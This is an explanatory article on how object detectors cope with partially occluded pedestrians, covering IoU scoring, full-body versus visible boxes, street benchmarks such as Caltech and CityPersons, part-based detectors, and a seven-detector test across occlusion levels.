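# Finding a person from part of the body: how well object detectors cope with partial occlusion

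## What it means for a detector to find a partly hidden person

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. Autonomous cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to identify what is in front of their cameras. Often a wall, a parked car or another person hides part of someone from the camera, which researchers call partial occlusion. The question is whether the detector still reports a person when only a face or a pair of legs is visible.

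How well a detector finds partly hidden people matters on the street. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) note in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* that over 70% of pedestrians in the Caltech dataset, which was filmed from a car, were partly hidden in at least one frame. It also matters for defences against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns optimised to make a model err. If a defence blanks out the pattern, the detector has to find the person from the rest of the body.

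Published accuracy figures alone don't establish how well a detector finds partly hidden people. A benchmark counts a detection as correct only if the box is in the right place. When a person's legs are behind a car, at least two boxes are defensible, one around the visible part of the body and one around the whole body, including the hidden legs.

### From an image to a list of boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) divides the work of a typical detector into four steps. First, a "backbone" network, usually taken from an image classifier, turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording which visual patterns occur where. Then the detector lays a dense grid of candidate boxes of many sizes and shapes over those maps. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN uses a small network to keep the candidates most likely to contain an object,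 about 1,000 for a 640 by 480 pixel image. A one-stage detector such as RetinaNet skips this filter and keeps all 163,206 candidates.

In the third step, one small network shifts and stretches each candidate box to fit the object more tightly, while another gives it a score for every class and for "background". The detector discards any box whose class scores all fall below a confidence threshold. Miller and colleagues used 0.3, but users can set their own, and the threshold can determine whether the detector finds a partly hidden person. Gilroy and colleagues ran two detectors on the same occluded pedestrian. Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of 88%. SSD, a one-stage design, returned 84 boxes, and the correct one had a confidence of only about 20%. At a threshold of 0.3, only Faster R-CNN finds this pedestrian.

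The last step removes duplicates, since many candidate boxes end up on the same object. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, measures the overlap between two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. IoU runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The method goes from the most confident box to the least and deletes any box whose IoU with a more confident box of the same class is above a threshold, typically 0.5.

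This works badly when people stand close together. The box around someone half hidden behind a friend overlaps the friend's box, so the procedure may delete it as a duplicate. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) point out in *CrowdHuman* that no setting avoids the problem, because a strict overlap limit loses people and a lenient one lets false detections through. Suppression can also keep the worse of two boxes. Miller and colleagues found that for about 7% of the objects their detectors missed, a badly placed box with a higher score had suppressed a well-placed, correctly labelled one. Some newer detectors do without suppression. In the 2026 YOLO27 family, which Sapkota and Karkee (2026) review in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, the larger models predict a final set of boxes directly, and the smaller ones can run with or without suppression.

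Most misses arise earlier, in the classifier. On COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the labelled objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. Miller and colleagues traced each miss to a step in the detection process. In about 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's, a candidate box fit the object but the classifier scored it as background. These figures cover all 80 kinds of object in COCO, hidden or not, so the rates for occluded people may differ. But they suggest that a detector that misses a pair of legs may well have had a box around them and scored it too low.

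### Full-body boxes and visible boxes

A person's occlusion level is the percentage of the person that is hidden. To estimate it, annotators commonly draw a full-body box around the whole person, including hidden parts, and a visible box around only the part that shows. Shao and colleagues divide the area of the visible box by the area of the full-body box to get a visible ratio, then subtract that ratio from 1 to estimate the occlusion level. The estimate is rough because a box around a walking person also contains a good deal of background. Street benchmarks sort pedestrians by occlusion level into broad bands such as "partial" and "heavy".

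The full-body box is partly a guess. In *CityPersons* (2017), a dataset of street scenes, annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and the box followed automatically, with a width of 0.41 times its height. If a car hid the feet, the annotator had to estimate their position. Shao and colleagues let annotators complete the hidden part more freely, to allow for varied poses, and warn that different annotators may complete it quite differently. The visible box requires no such guess. In *CityPersons*, it is the tightest box around the person's outlined pixels.

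### How COCO labels people who are partly hidden

Many general-purpose detectors learn from COCO, so its labelling convention affects what they return. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe in *Microsoft COCO* how crowd workers noted which categories appeared in each photograph, marked every instance and traced its outline. The box is the tightest one around that outline. Lin and colleagues sought cluttered scenes in which objects are partly hidden, and the first release alone contains nearly 270,000 outlined people. The labels don't record how much of a person is hidden, and there is no category for faces, hands or legs, although Lin and colleagues thought that categories for parts would be useful.

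When a face appears above a wall, the correct COCO annotation is a small box around the face, labeled "person". Shao and colleagues also list COCO as having boxes around only the visible part of each person. The driving dataset KITTI has only full-body boxes, while Caltech and CityPersons have both kinds.

The workers did not always follow the convention. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of outlines and found that workers had sometimes traced around an obstacle, such as figurines in front of a television, and sometimes straight over it. They also found unlabelled objects. Their corrected validation set has 40,689 instances, up from 36,781 in the original, and all fifty detectors they tested scored higher on it, even though each had been trained on the uncorrected outlines. Those scores compare outlines, and boxes are probably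 less affected. Tracing over a figurine in the middle of a screen does not change the box around the screen. The box changes only when the obstacle hides an edge of the object.

Researchers treat the output of COCO-trained detectors as visible boxes. *Visible Feature Guidance for Crowd Pedestrian Detection* (2020) used a COCO-trained Mask R-CNN to generate visible boxes for the cars in KITTI, which has only full boxes. Mask R-CNN is a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects.

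COCO is useful training data for partial-view detection, meaning detection when only a stated part of the object is visible, because it labels heads over counters and legs under tables as "person". It provides much less training on crowds. Once workers had outlined 10 to 15 people in a photograph, they marked the rest as a single "crowd" region, which the scoring ignores. Shao and colleagues counted pairs of people whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5, and found about 0.02 pairs per image in COCO, compared with 2.4 in their own dataset.

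A detector trained on full-body boxes learns instead to extend the box from visible legs up to where the head should be. Shao and colleagues expected this to be harder than boxing only the visible part, but their results were mixed. They trained and tested two detectors on each kind of label. Faster R-CNN found 91.5% of labelled people with visible boxes and 90.2% with full-body boxes, while RetinaNet found 91.0% and 93.8%. Detectors can therefore learn either convention, but problems arise when a detector trained on one is scored on a benchmark that uses the other.

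### How a benchmark scores a box

A detection is a hit, or true positive, if its class matches the label and its IoU with the label reaches a threshold. Lin and colleagues described a threshold of 0.5 as standard. A detection that matches no label is a false positive, and a label with no matching detection is a false negative, or miss. Only one detection can count as a hit for each label.

Two ratios follow. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are hits:

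precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision (AP) removes the need to pick one threshold. The evaluation sorts all detections in the dataset by confidence, computes precision and recall at each point down the list, and takes the area under the resulting curve, as Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) explain in *TIDE*, a toolkit for diagnosing detection errors. COCO's version averages precision over 101 fixed values of recall, according to Ronchi and Perona (2017) in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*.

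Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so a high score requires tight boxes as well as correct labels. This is still the usual measure of detector performance. For example, the YOLO27 models score between 42.3 and 60.4 out of 100 at an image size of 640 pixels.

### One person, two labels

A standing person might have a full-body label 80 pixels wide and 200 high, an area of 16,000 pixels. If a wall hides the upper half and the detector draws an 80-by-100 box exactly around the legs and hips, the two boxes overlap by 8,000 pixels and together cover 16,000. The IoU is therefore 0.5, exactly at the usual threshold.

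Now suppose only the face is visible. The detector reports "person" with a 25 by 30 box around the face, which is 750 pixels. The box's IoU with the full-body label is 750 / 16,000, or about 0.05, so the benchmark records a miss even though the detector gave the right class in the right place. The IoU would be 1 against a visible box drawn around the same face. If the annotator had included some hair and neck and drawn the visible box at 30 by 40, the IoU would be 0.63 and the detection would still be a hit.

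| Box labelled "person" | IoU with the full-body label | IoU with an exact visible box | Share of the reported box inside the full-body label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half, 80 by 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Face, 25 by 30 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bare wall beside the person, 25 by 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In general, a perfect visible box lies inside the full-body box, so its IoU with the full-body label equals the visible ratio. When that ratio is below 0.5, a detector that boxes exactly the visible part will always fail the 0.5 threshold. COCO's averaging over ten IoU thresholds makes the penalty heavier. If a test set contained only half-hidden people with full-body labels, a detector that found every person and boxed the visible half perfectly would pass at most one of the ten thresholds, and its mAP could not exceed 10 out of 100.

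A low score can therefore mean "not found" or "found with a short box", and these need different fixes. Bolya and colleagues built *TIDE* partly to separate them. If a box has the right class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, the toolkit counts a localisation error. At 0.1 or below, it counts a background error, as if the detector had reported a person where there was nothing. The same limits are still in use, for instance in *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026). However, they separate only some short boxes from boxes on empty background. A box of 80 by 60 around the shins has an IoU of 0.3 and counts as a localisation error, so an analyst can spot it. The face box, at 0.05, counts as a background error, just like the box on the bare wall, and the person is also counted as missed.

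Badly placed boxes are common enough to matter. When Miller and colleagues sorted their detectors' misses on COCO by the *TIDE* categories, 47 to 52% were plain misses, while 40 to 42% involved a poorly placed box that partly overlapped an object, sometimes with the wrong class as well. COCO's boxes cover only the visible part of an object, so few of these placement errors can come from a mismatch between visible and full-body boxes. Scoring the same detectors against full-body labels would produce more of them.

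A less strict measure is intersection over area (IoA), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area of one of them. Dividing by the area of the reported box gives the last column of the table and distinguishes the face from the wall. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) divide by the area of the label instead in *ObjectSeeker*, a defence against hiding attacks, which try to make a detector miss an object that is there. They count an object as detected if a box of the right class covers more than a chosen share of the label, and they use this rule to define certified recall, the share of objects provably detected under attack. The rule fits the purpose, because an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has failed if the detector still boxes the legs. The share needs to be chosen carefully, though, because the face box falls just short at 5%, while a threshold of zero accepts both the face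 box and a neighbour's box that overlaps the person's shoulder.

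## Occluded pedestrians in street benchmarks, and detectors trained on body parts

The best-known tests on partly hidden people use street scenes filmed from a moving car. *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2012) describes the Caltech dataset, which covers about ten hours of driving around Los Angeles, with some 2,300 pedestrians labelled across 250,000 frames. Of the pedestrians, 29% stayed in full view throughout, 53% were occluded in some frames and 19% in all of them. The 70% figure quoted earlier comes from this count of people. Occlusion is less common when counted by frame, as about 126,000 of the 350,000 labelled boxes, or 36%, show an occluded pedestrian.

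Dollár and colleagues averaged the occlusion patterns of about 54,000 partly hidden pedestrians in the Caltech benchmark and found that obstacles mostly covered the lower body, especially the feet, while the head usually stayed visible. This is probably because cars, bins and hedges stand on the ground. They also mention a less likely explanation, that annotators overlook pedestrians when only the feet show. They then laid a grid of three by six cells over the body and recorded the smallest block of cells that contained the visible part. Of the 126 possible blocks, seven accounted for nearly 97% of cases, and almost all of those were people hidden from below or from the side. Caltech is therefore a fair test of finding people by their head and shoulders, but it has few examples of legs on their own.

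*CityPersons*, filmed mostly in German city centres, is more crowded than Caltech, with about seven people per image. Fewer than 30% of its pedestrians are fully visible, compared with over 60% in Caltech. Its occlusion patterns are also more varied, and some hide over 90% of the body.

### Occlusion bands

Caltech sorts occluded pedestrians into "partial" (1 to 35% hidden) and "heavy" (35 to 80%), and treats anything above 80% as fully occluded. Papers usually lead with the score on a subset called "Reasonable", which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. This subset leaves out most occluded pedestrians. Among Caltech's occluded boxes, 10% are partial, 35% heavy and 44% full, and the remaining 11% have no usable visible box.

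Other benchmarks use different occlusion thresholds, and even on CityPersons, papers define "heavy" occlusion differently. *Bi-box Regression for Pedestrian Detection and Occlusion Estimation* (Zhou and Yuan, 2018) limits it to 80% hidden, while *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) sets no upper limit.

| Benchmark | Mostly visible subset | Heavily occluded subset | Minimum height |
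|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Up to 35% hidden | 36 to 80% hidden | 50 pixels |
| CityPersons, as used by Zhou and Yuan | Up to 35% | 35 to 80% | 50 pixels |
| CityPersons, as used by Feifel and colleagues | Up to 35% | 35 to 100% | 50 pixels |
| EuroCity Persons | Under 40% | 40 to 80% | 40 pixels |

KITTI has no percentages at all. Its annotators chose between "fully visible", "partly occluded", "largely occluded" and "unknown".

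A pedestrian who is 38% hidden counts as heavily occluded in Caltech but as mostly visible in EuroCity Persons. Even if benchmarks used the same occlusion bands, their scores would not be comparable, because the images differ too. Zhou and Yuan trained the same detector, a version of Fast R-CNN, on Caltech and on CityPersons. On the Reasonable subsets it did better on Caltech, with a miss rate of 10.3% against 12.9%. On the heavy subsets it did slightly better on CityPersons, with 48.9% against 49.4%, so no single correction factor could convert one benchmark's scores into the other's.

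The bands are also coarse. A person who is 36% hidden and one who is 80% hidden share a band, although more than three times as much of the first person's body is visible. Gilroy and colleagues therefore tested detectors on a finer scale. Feifel and colleagues object that the bands don't account for danger, because the Reasonable subset can leave out a half-hidden pedestrian directly in front of the car while including a distant one on the pavement. They propose a separate category for clearly visible people within braking range, which they put at 22 metres for a car at 30 km/h.

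### How many heavily occluded pedestrians detectors miss

Pedestrian benchmarks usually report the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, at a stated number of false positives per image. Dollár and colleagues read it off at nine points, from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the nine values:

log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

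The log-average miss rate is usually close to the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image, or one false box in every ten images. The Caltech pedestrian benchmark matches detections to the full-body box, even when most of the body is hidden.

By this measure SDS-RCNN, one of the strongest detectors of 2017, missed 7.4% of pedestrians on Caltech's Reasonable subset and 58.5% on the heavy one. Zhou and Yuan describe these two numbers as miss rates at 0.1 false positives per image in their text and as log-average miss rates in their plots, but the difference matters little in practice. On the partial subset alone the rate was 14.9%, so even modest occlusion raised the miss rate.

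Later detectors narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a comparison of ten methods published up to 2022, Feifel and colleagues list F2DNet as the best on CityPersons, with log-average miss rates of 8.7% on the Reasonable subset and 32.6% on the heavily occluded subset. Most of the others had miss rates between 43 and 54% on the heavily occluded subset.

The newest results use other measures. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, a large one-stage detector, on KITTI. It missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. These percentages weren't measured at a fixed rate of false positives, so the 27% doesn't show an improvement on F2DNet's 32.6%. But the same detector, on the same images, missed largely occluded pedestrians nine times as often as fully visible ones, which shows that occlusion is still a problem.

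KITTI's labels cover the full body, so some of those misses may have been boxes that were too short to match a label. Onyenweaku and colleagues checked the height of the boxes that did match. The median was 99 to 100% of the labelled height at every occlusion level, so the detector had learned to extend its boxes over hidden legs. However, 15% of the matched boxes on largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% on visible pedestrians. The check excluded any boxes too short to match, which would have counted as misses.

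In a larger study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons whose joints had been marked as visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These figures don't isolate the effect of any one part, because joints are often hidden together, as when a car covers both the ankles and the knees. They do suggest that lower-body occlusion, the most common kind on streets, is also the most damaging to detection.

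The penalty varied widely between detectors. For the small version of YOLOv12 trained on COCO, the miss rate was 32.7 points higher when the left ankle was hidden. After further training on CityPersons, this gap fell to 20.9 points, although the overall miss rate at that threshold rose slightly. Part of the change may come from differences in how the two datasets draw bounding boxes.

### How an occluder misleads a full-body detector

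A detector trained on full-body labels scores a window the size of a whole person. When a parked car hides someone below the chest, most of that window shows the car. Training examples nearly always had legs in the lower part of the window, so the car's bonnet and headlight reduce the "person" score. The head and shoulders raise it, but they occupy only the top of the window. If the total falls below the confidence threshold, the detector misses the person even though their face is clearly visible.

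In *Multi-label Learning of Part Detectors for Heavily Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, Zhou and Yuan (2017) say this is probably why full-body detectors do so badly on the heavy subset. In one of their images, a full-body detector ranked a heavily occluded pedestrian last among its top five detections.

Training can worsen the problem. Some detectors are trained without heavily occluded examples; the baseline detectors in *CityPersons*, for instance, were trained only on the Reasonable subset. Others are trained on such examples but may learn from badly chosen windows, because any candidate box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the full-body label normally counts as a positive example. Suppose a label is 80 pixels wide and 200 high, and a car hides all but the top 60 pixels of the person. A candidate of the same size placed 50 pixels too low has an IoU of 150/250, or 0.6, so it counts as positive.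 Yet it contains only 10 of the 60 visible rows, so the detector is trained to classify an image that is almost entirely car as a pedestrian.

### Switching parts on and off

One remedy is to let the detector disregard what it can't find. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), in *Detect What You Can*, built a model of animals with four components: the whole body, the head, the torso and the legs. Each component has a position, a size and a switch. For any arrangement, the model computes

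score = appearance of each component that is on + fit between each pair that is on + a bias for that combination of switches

A component that is off adds nothing to the first two terms, so hidden legs don't lower the score as they would in a full-body window. The bias, learned from training images, reflects how plausible each combination of components is, so the model can't switch off every component that would lower the score. Every component connects to every other one, so the head and legs stay connected when the torso is removed.

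To find an animal, the program collects about 15 likely positions for each component, scores up to a few thousand combinations and keeps the best. If the whole-body component is switched off, a linear formula estimates the full box from the remaining parts, such as a cow's head and torso.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep, but not on people. It reached an mAP of 32.3, compared with 25.0 for the standard part-based detector whose templates it used. With every switch forced on, mAP fell to 16.6, so adding parts helped only when the model could also drop them. Occlusion was only one reason for dropping them, so the gain can't be credited to handling occlusion alone. A curled-up cat, for example, is fully visible but fits no whole-body template, and a distant bird's legs are too small to detect. The method also needed boxes around the body parts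 in every training image, and took about 16 seconds per image on a single processor.

### Combining the scores of many part detectors

A second approach trains a separate detector for each part and merges their scores. If a car hides the legs, the head-and-shoulders detector can still give a high score. *Deep Learning Strong Parts for Pedestrian Detection* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2015) describes DeepParts, a system that divides the body into a grid three cells wide and six high. Every rectangle of at least two by two cells is a part, which gives 45 parts including the whole body. Each part has its own neural network, trained only on pedestrians for whom that part was visible. A linear classifier then learns how much weight to give each of the 45 scores.

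On Caltech's Reasonable subset, the best single full-body network had a log-average miss rate of 16.4%. A network given only the upper body had a rate of 26.0%, so it found most pedestrians without their legs in view. Combining all 45 parts lowered the rate to 13.1%. Allowing for small misplacements of the candidate boxes, which matter more for small parts, lowered it to 11.9%.

Averaging several networks often works better than using one, whatever parts of the body they cover. To check for this effect, Tian and colleagues combined six full-body networks with different designs and training histories. The miss rate was still 15.5%, so the benefit came mainly from using different parts. Six well-chosen parts did almost as well as 45, with a miss rate of 12.3%. Choosing the six parts that performed best individually gave 15.3%, because good detectors of similar regions fail on the same people.

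On the heavy subset, DeepParts still missed 60.4% of pedestrians. It also takes a lot of computation, since even the reduced version runs six networks on each candidate. It needs no labels for individual body parts, but each training pedestrian must have a full-body box and a box around the visible part, which are used to work out which cells are hidden.

Zhou and Yuan's 2017 system reduces computation by training 20 part detectors together. The detectors share one network and one set of decision trees, and each tree returns a score for every part. The final score is the average of the 15 highest part scores. Using only the highest score would let one noisy detector cause a false alarm, while averaging all 20 would include the low scores from hidden parts. Testing an image took 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for 20 separately trained detectors.

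The system's miss rate on the heavy subset was 49.2%, compared with 74.4% for RPN+BF, the published full-body detector it built on. Averaging the part scores contributed only 1.3 points of that improvement. Zhou and Yuan's retrained version of RPN+BF scored 58.9%, and a full-body detector trained with some partly occluded examples scored 56.6%. Training this full-body detector jointly with the part detectors, using labels showing which parts of each person were visible, helped more than averaging did and lowered its miss rate to 50.5% before any scores were merged.

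### Predicting the visible box and the full box together

Zhou and Yuan's 2018 detector uses two network branches instead of predefined parts. For each candidate box, one branch predicts a box around the full body and the other predicts a box around the visible part. Each branch also scores the candidate as pedestrian or background. Comparing the two predicted boxes gives an estimate of the occlusion level.

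The detector adds the raw scores of the two branches before turning the sum into a probability, which multiplies the branches' odds. Suppose the full-body branch gives a half-hidden person a probability of 0.40 (odds of 2 to 3) and the visible branch gives 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1). The combined odds are 8 to 3, or a probability of 0.73, so a doubtful candidate becomes a fairly confident detection.

This helps only if the branches make different mistakes. Most training pedestrians are largely visible, so their two boxes nearly coincide and the branches would tend to learn the same thing. To make the branches differ, Zhou and Yuan train the visible branch to shrink its box to a tiny patch at the centre whenever the candidate is not a pedestrian. They also require a positive example to cover at least half of the visible part as well as overlap the full-body label. The misplaced box in the example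 above, which covers a sixth of the visible part, would no longer qualify.

On Caltech's heavy subset, the ordinary Fast R-CNN had a miss rate of 49.4%. The stricter choice of examples alone reduced this to 46.1%, and the complete two-branch method reduced it to 43.9%. On the Reasonable subset the improvement was smaller, from 10.3% to 9.4%. CityPersons showed a similar gain on heavy occlusion, from 48.9% to 44.9%. More than half of the improvement on Caltech's heavy subset came from changing the training examples, which does not add to the running time. When the rule was made stricter still, requiring a candidate to cover 90% of the visible part, too few examples remained and the miss rate rose to 50.6%.

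The method adds only a second branch to the network. Its main drawback is that every training pedestrian must be annotated with both boxes, so KITTI's labels alone are not enough for training.

### What remains of these methods

Some specialised systems still use explicit part detectors. *A lightweight YOLOv5-FFM model for occlusion pedestrian detection* (2024) describes a detector that finds visible regions of the body and reconstructs the full box from them. Unlike full-body detectors, it can report two people when one person stands in an unusual pose, because different parts can lead to different full boxes. Visible-box labels are also still available for training. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) notes that the CrowdHuman dataset gives each person a head box as well as visible and full-body boxes.

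General-purpose detectors such as YOLOv12 have neither separate part scores nor a second box for the visible region, so they have to learn about occlusion from their training images, which can work well. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' comparison, the detector least affected by hidden joints was a Cascade R-CNN, a general two-stage detector trained on several large and varied datasets before CityPersons. It missed 5.6% of pedestrians overall, and a hidden left ankle added 6.4 points, about a fifth of the increase for the COCO-trained YOLOv12. The comparison changes both architecture and training data, so it can't show which mattered more.

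Developers can also simulate occlusion by covering parts of people in the training images. When Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x this way, its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 rose by about 4 percentage points on the hard cases in KITTI but did not improve on CityPersons.

They had more success estimating occlusion after detection, which the two-branch method could do only with visible-box labels. Their method compares two estimates of a pedestrian's distance. One is based on the height of the full-body box, which an obstacle barely changes, and the other comes from a depth model, which measures the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, often the obstacle itself. If the second estimate is much shorter than the first, something is probably standing in front of the person. Given one heavily occluded and one fully visible pedestrian from KITTI, the method ranked the occluded one as more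 hidden about 91% of the time, without using occlusion labels. It works only on people the detector has already found, so it can't help with the 27% that YOLOv8x missed.

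## Seven detectors tested on 820 pedestrians from fully visible to almost hidden

Street benchmarks sort pedestrians into two or three broad occlusion bands. The people in those bands also differ in distance, lighting and weather, so occlusion may be only part of the reason a detector misses more people in the heavy band. Gilroy and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of occlusion. They divided 820 pedestrians from 724 images into ten levels, from 0–9% hidden to 90–99%, with at least 55 people in each, and ran seven popular detectors on them.

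Some of the images show people behind real obstacles and come from Partial ReID, a dataset for recognising the same person in different photographs. For others, the researchers pasted obstacles onto Partial ReID photographs of whole people. The rest come from public collections, including CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. Pasting helps to provide examples of occlusion levels that ordinary photographs rarely cover. But a pasted object may not match the lighting or sharpness of the photograph, and a detector might react to that mismatch as well as to the occlusion. Gilroy and colleagues report the results for real and pasted obstacles together, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

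### Measuring how much of the body is hidden

Earlier benchmarks estimate occlusion by comparing two boxes, one of which is partly a guess. In *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022), Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues replaced the boxes with a scale based on body parts. They adapted it from the Rule of Nines, which emergency doctors use to estimate how much of a patient's skin is burned.

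The method has three steps. First, a relative of Faster R-CNN locates 17 keypoints on the body, such as the nose, elbows and knees, and gives each one a visibility score. Keypoints that score below a threshold count as hidden. *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification using Keypoint Detection* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2021), which describes a forerunner of the method, sets this threshold at 0.15.

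Next, Mask R-CNN outlines the visible pixels of the person, and any keypoint outside the outline also counts as hidden. This check, which the 2021 version lacked, is useful because a keypoint detector can correctly locate a knee hidden behind a bin. Finally, the program works out which body parts are visible and adds up their shares of the body surface.

| Body part | Share of body surface | Keypoints that must be visible |
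|---|---|---|
| Head | 9% | Nose, an eye or an ear |
| Upper torso | 18% | Both shoulders |
| Lower torso | 18% | Both hips |
| Each upper arm | 4.5% | Shoulder and elbow |
| Each lower arm | 4.5% | Elbow and wrist |
| Each upper leg | 9% | Hip and knee |
| Each lower leg | 9% | Knee and ankle |

The shares add up to 99%, which is presumably why the test covers 0 to 99% occlusion. In the original Rule of Nines, the remaining 1% is the groin, which has no keypoint of its own.

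If a car hides someone's lower torso and both legs, the person is 18 + 36 = 54% hidden. A person is 90% hidden if only the head shows above a wall or only one shin shows below a van. The scale therefore doesn't account for how recognisable the visible part is.

The percentages are rough because each part counts as either wholly visible or wholly hidden. A lamp post in front of one shoulder counts as hiding the upper torso and an upper arm, or 22.5% of the body, even though most of the chest may still be in view. A bag held against the middle of the chest counts as hiding nothing, because both shoulders are still visible. The scale also includes self-occlusion, when one part of the body hides another, so someone standing in profile can count as partly hidden with nothing in front of them.

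To check the scale, Gilroy and colleagues pasted obstacles onto photographs of people walking, running and cycling, and measured how many of each person's pixels the obstacles covered. Across 200 images, the body-part scale followed the pixel measurement more closely than the box ratio from *CityPersons* did. The method could miss people in blurred or low-resolution images, or people whose outline blended into the background. An obstacle that cut a person into separate pieces could make the program count two people or leave out one of the pieces. For the 820-person test, the researchers checked difficult cases at very high occlusion by hand.

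Mask R-CNN is both part of the measuring method and one of the seven detectors tested. If people it failed to outline were less likely to be included in the dataset, the test would favour it, especially at high occlusion. The manual checks should reduce this risk but may not remove it.

### The seven detectors and their overall scores

All seven detectors were trained on COCO, and Gilroy and colleagues used publicly available weights without further training on pedestrians. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and R-FCN are two-stage detectors, while RetinaNet, SSD and SSDlite are one-stage detectors. SSDlite is a version of SSD with a lighter network.

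CenterNet instead represents each object by the point at the centre of its box. The network produces a heat map whose peaks mark likely centres, then predicts the width and height of the box from the image features at each peak.

The table gives each detector's mAP on the 820 pedestrians, out of 100. Because "person" is the only class that matters here, mAP is the average over COCO's ten IoU thresholds. The last column gives the same architectures' scores on all 80 COCO classes, according to PyTorch, a software library that distributes five of them.

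| Detector | Type | mAP on the 820 pedestrians | AP on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | Centre point | 53.3 | – |
| SSDlite | One-stage | 46.4 | 21.3 |
| SSD | One-stage | 41.2 | 25.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | 41.1 | 37.9 |
| R-FCN | Two-stage | 41.1 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 39.8 | 37.0 |
| RetinaNet | One-stage | 36.1 | 36.4 |

The ranking on occluded pedestrians differs from the ranking on COCO. SSDlite has the lowest COCO score of the five but came second on the occluded pedestrians, ahead of Mask R-CNN, which has the highest COCO score. Image size may explain part of the difference. SSD and SSDlite shrink every image to about 300 by 300 pixels, which loses the detail needed for COCO's many small objects but matters less for a person who fills much of the frame. The confidence threshold may also have raised the SSD models' scores.

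### Where detection starts to fail

Every detector's mAP fell as occlusion increased. In general, true positives began to drop markedly once more than half of the person was hidden. RetinaNet's true positives began to drop at 30% occlusion, and above that level it missed more people than any other detector. SSD and SSDlite were the last to drop, keeping a very high share of true positives up to 60% occlusion.

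CenterNet had the highest mAP up to 80% occlusion, and Mask R-CNN had the highest above that. At high occlusion the two SSD models had more true positives than CenterNet, but mAP also depends on how tightly the boxes fit, and Gilroy and colleagues report that CenterNet's were the most precise. Mask R-CNN's lead above 80% is less certain because Mask R-CNN was also used in measuring occlusion.

Small differences between detectors at a single occlusion level are weak evidence that one is better than another. With 55 people, a measured hit rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The overall decline is much better supported because it appears in all seven detectors.

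The 50% turning point needs more caution because Gilroy and colleagues don't specify whether their labelled boxes cover the whole body or only the visible part. COCO-trained detectors usually draw a box around only the visible part. If the labels cover the whole body, those boxes would stop counting as hits at about 50% occlusion, and some of the lost true positives could be people the detector had found.

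This can't easily explain the whole pattern, since RetinaNet declined well before 50% and the SSD models declined after it. Still, the SSD models returned far more boxes than the others, so they had more chances to match either kind of label.

The researchers also ran the seven detectors on KITTI, using 1,669 fully visible pedestrians, 236 partly occluded ones and 208 whom annotators had marked as difficult to see. Scores fell from each group to the next, as they had with rising occlusion in the new dataset, but a different detector, Mask R-CNN, did best overall. KITTI's wide-angle street images include many small or badly lit people, so the decline can't be attributed to occlusion alone. The change in the top detector suggests that a detector's ranking on one dataset is a poor predictor of its ranking on another.

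### Hits and false positives

A detector's hit rate means little without its number of false positives, because a detector could find almost everyone, however well hidden, by covering the image with boxes labelled "person".

The SSD models' hit rates came with many false positives. Gilroy and colleagues report roughly 100 times as many as for Faster R-CNN and R-FCN, and about 16 times as many as for Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN found more people than Faster R-CNN above 40% occlusion, but with around four times as many false positives. These multiples are approximate, since the first two imply that the last should be about six. Occlusion had little effect on the number of false positives per image, because most of them were not on the target pedestrian.

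Part of the hundredfold gap may come from the detectors' confidence thresholds, which Gilroy and colleagues don't state. They obtained Faster R-CNN from a collection run by the company Voxel51, whose *Model Zoo API Reference* lists a default threshold of 0.3 for that detector.

SSD and SSDlite came from PyTorch's vision library, where the default confidence thresholds are much lower. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.ssd*, SSD keeps up to 200 boxes per image with a confidence above 0.01. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.ssdlite*, SSDlite keeps up to 300 with a confidence above 0.001.

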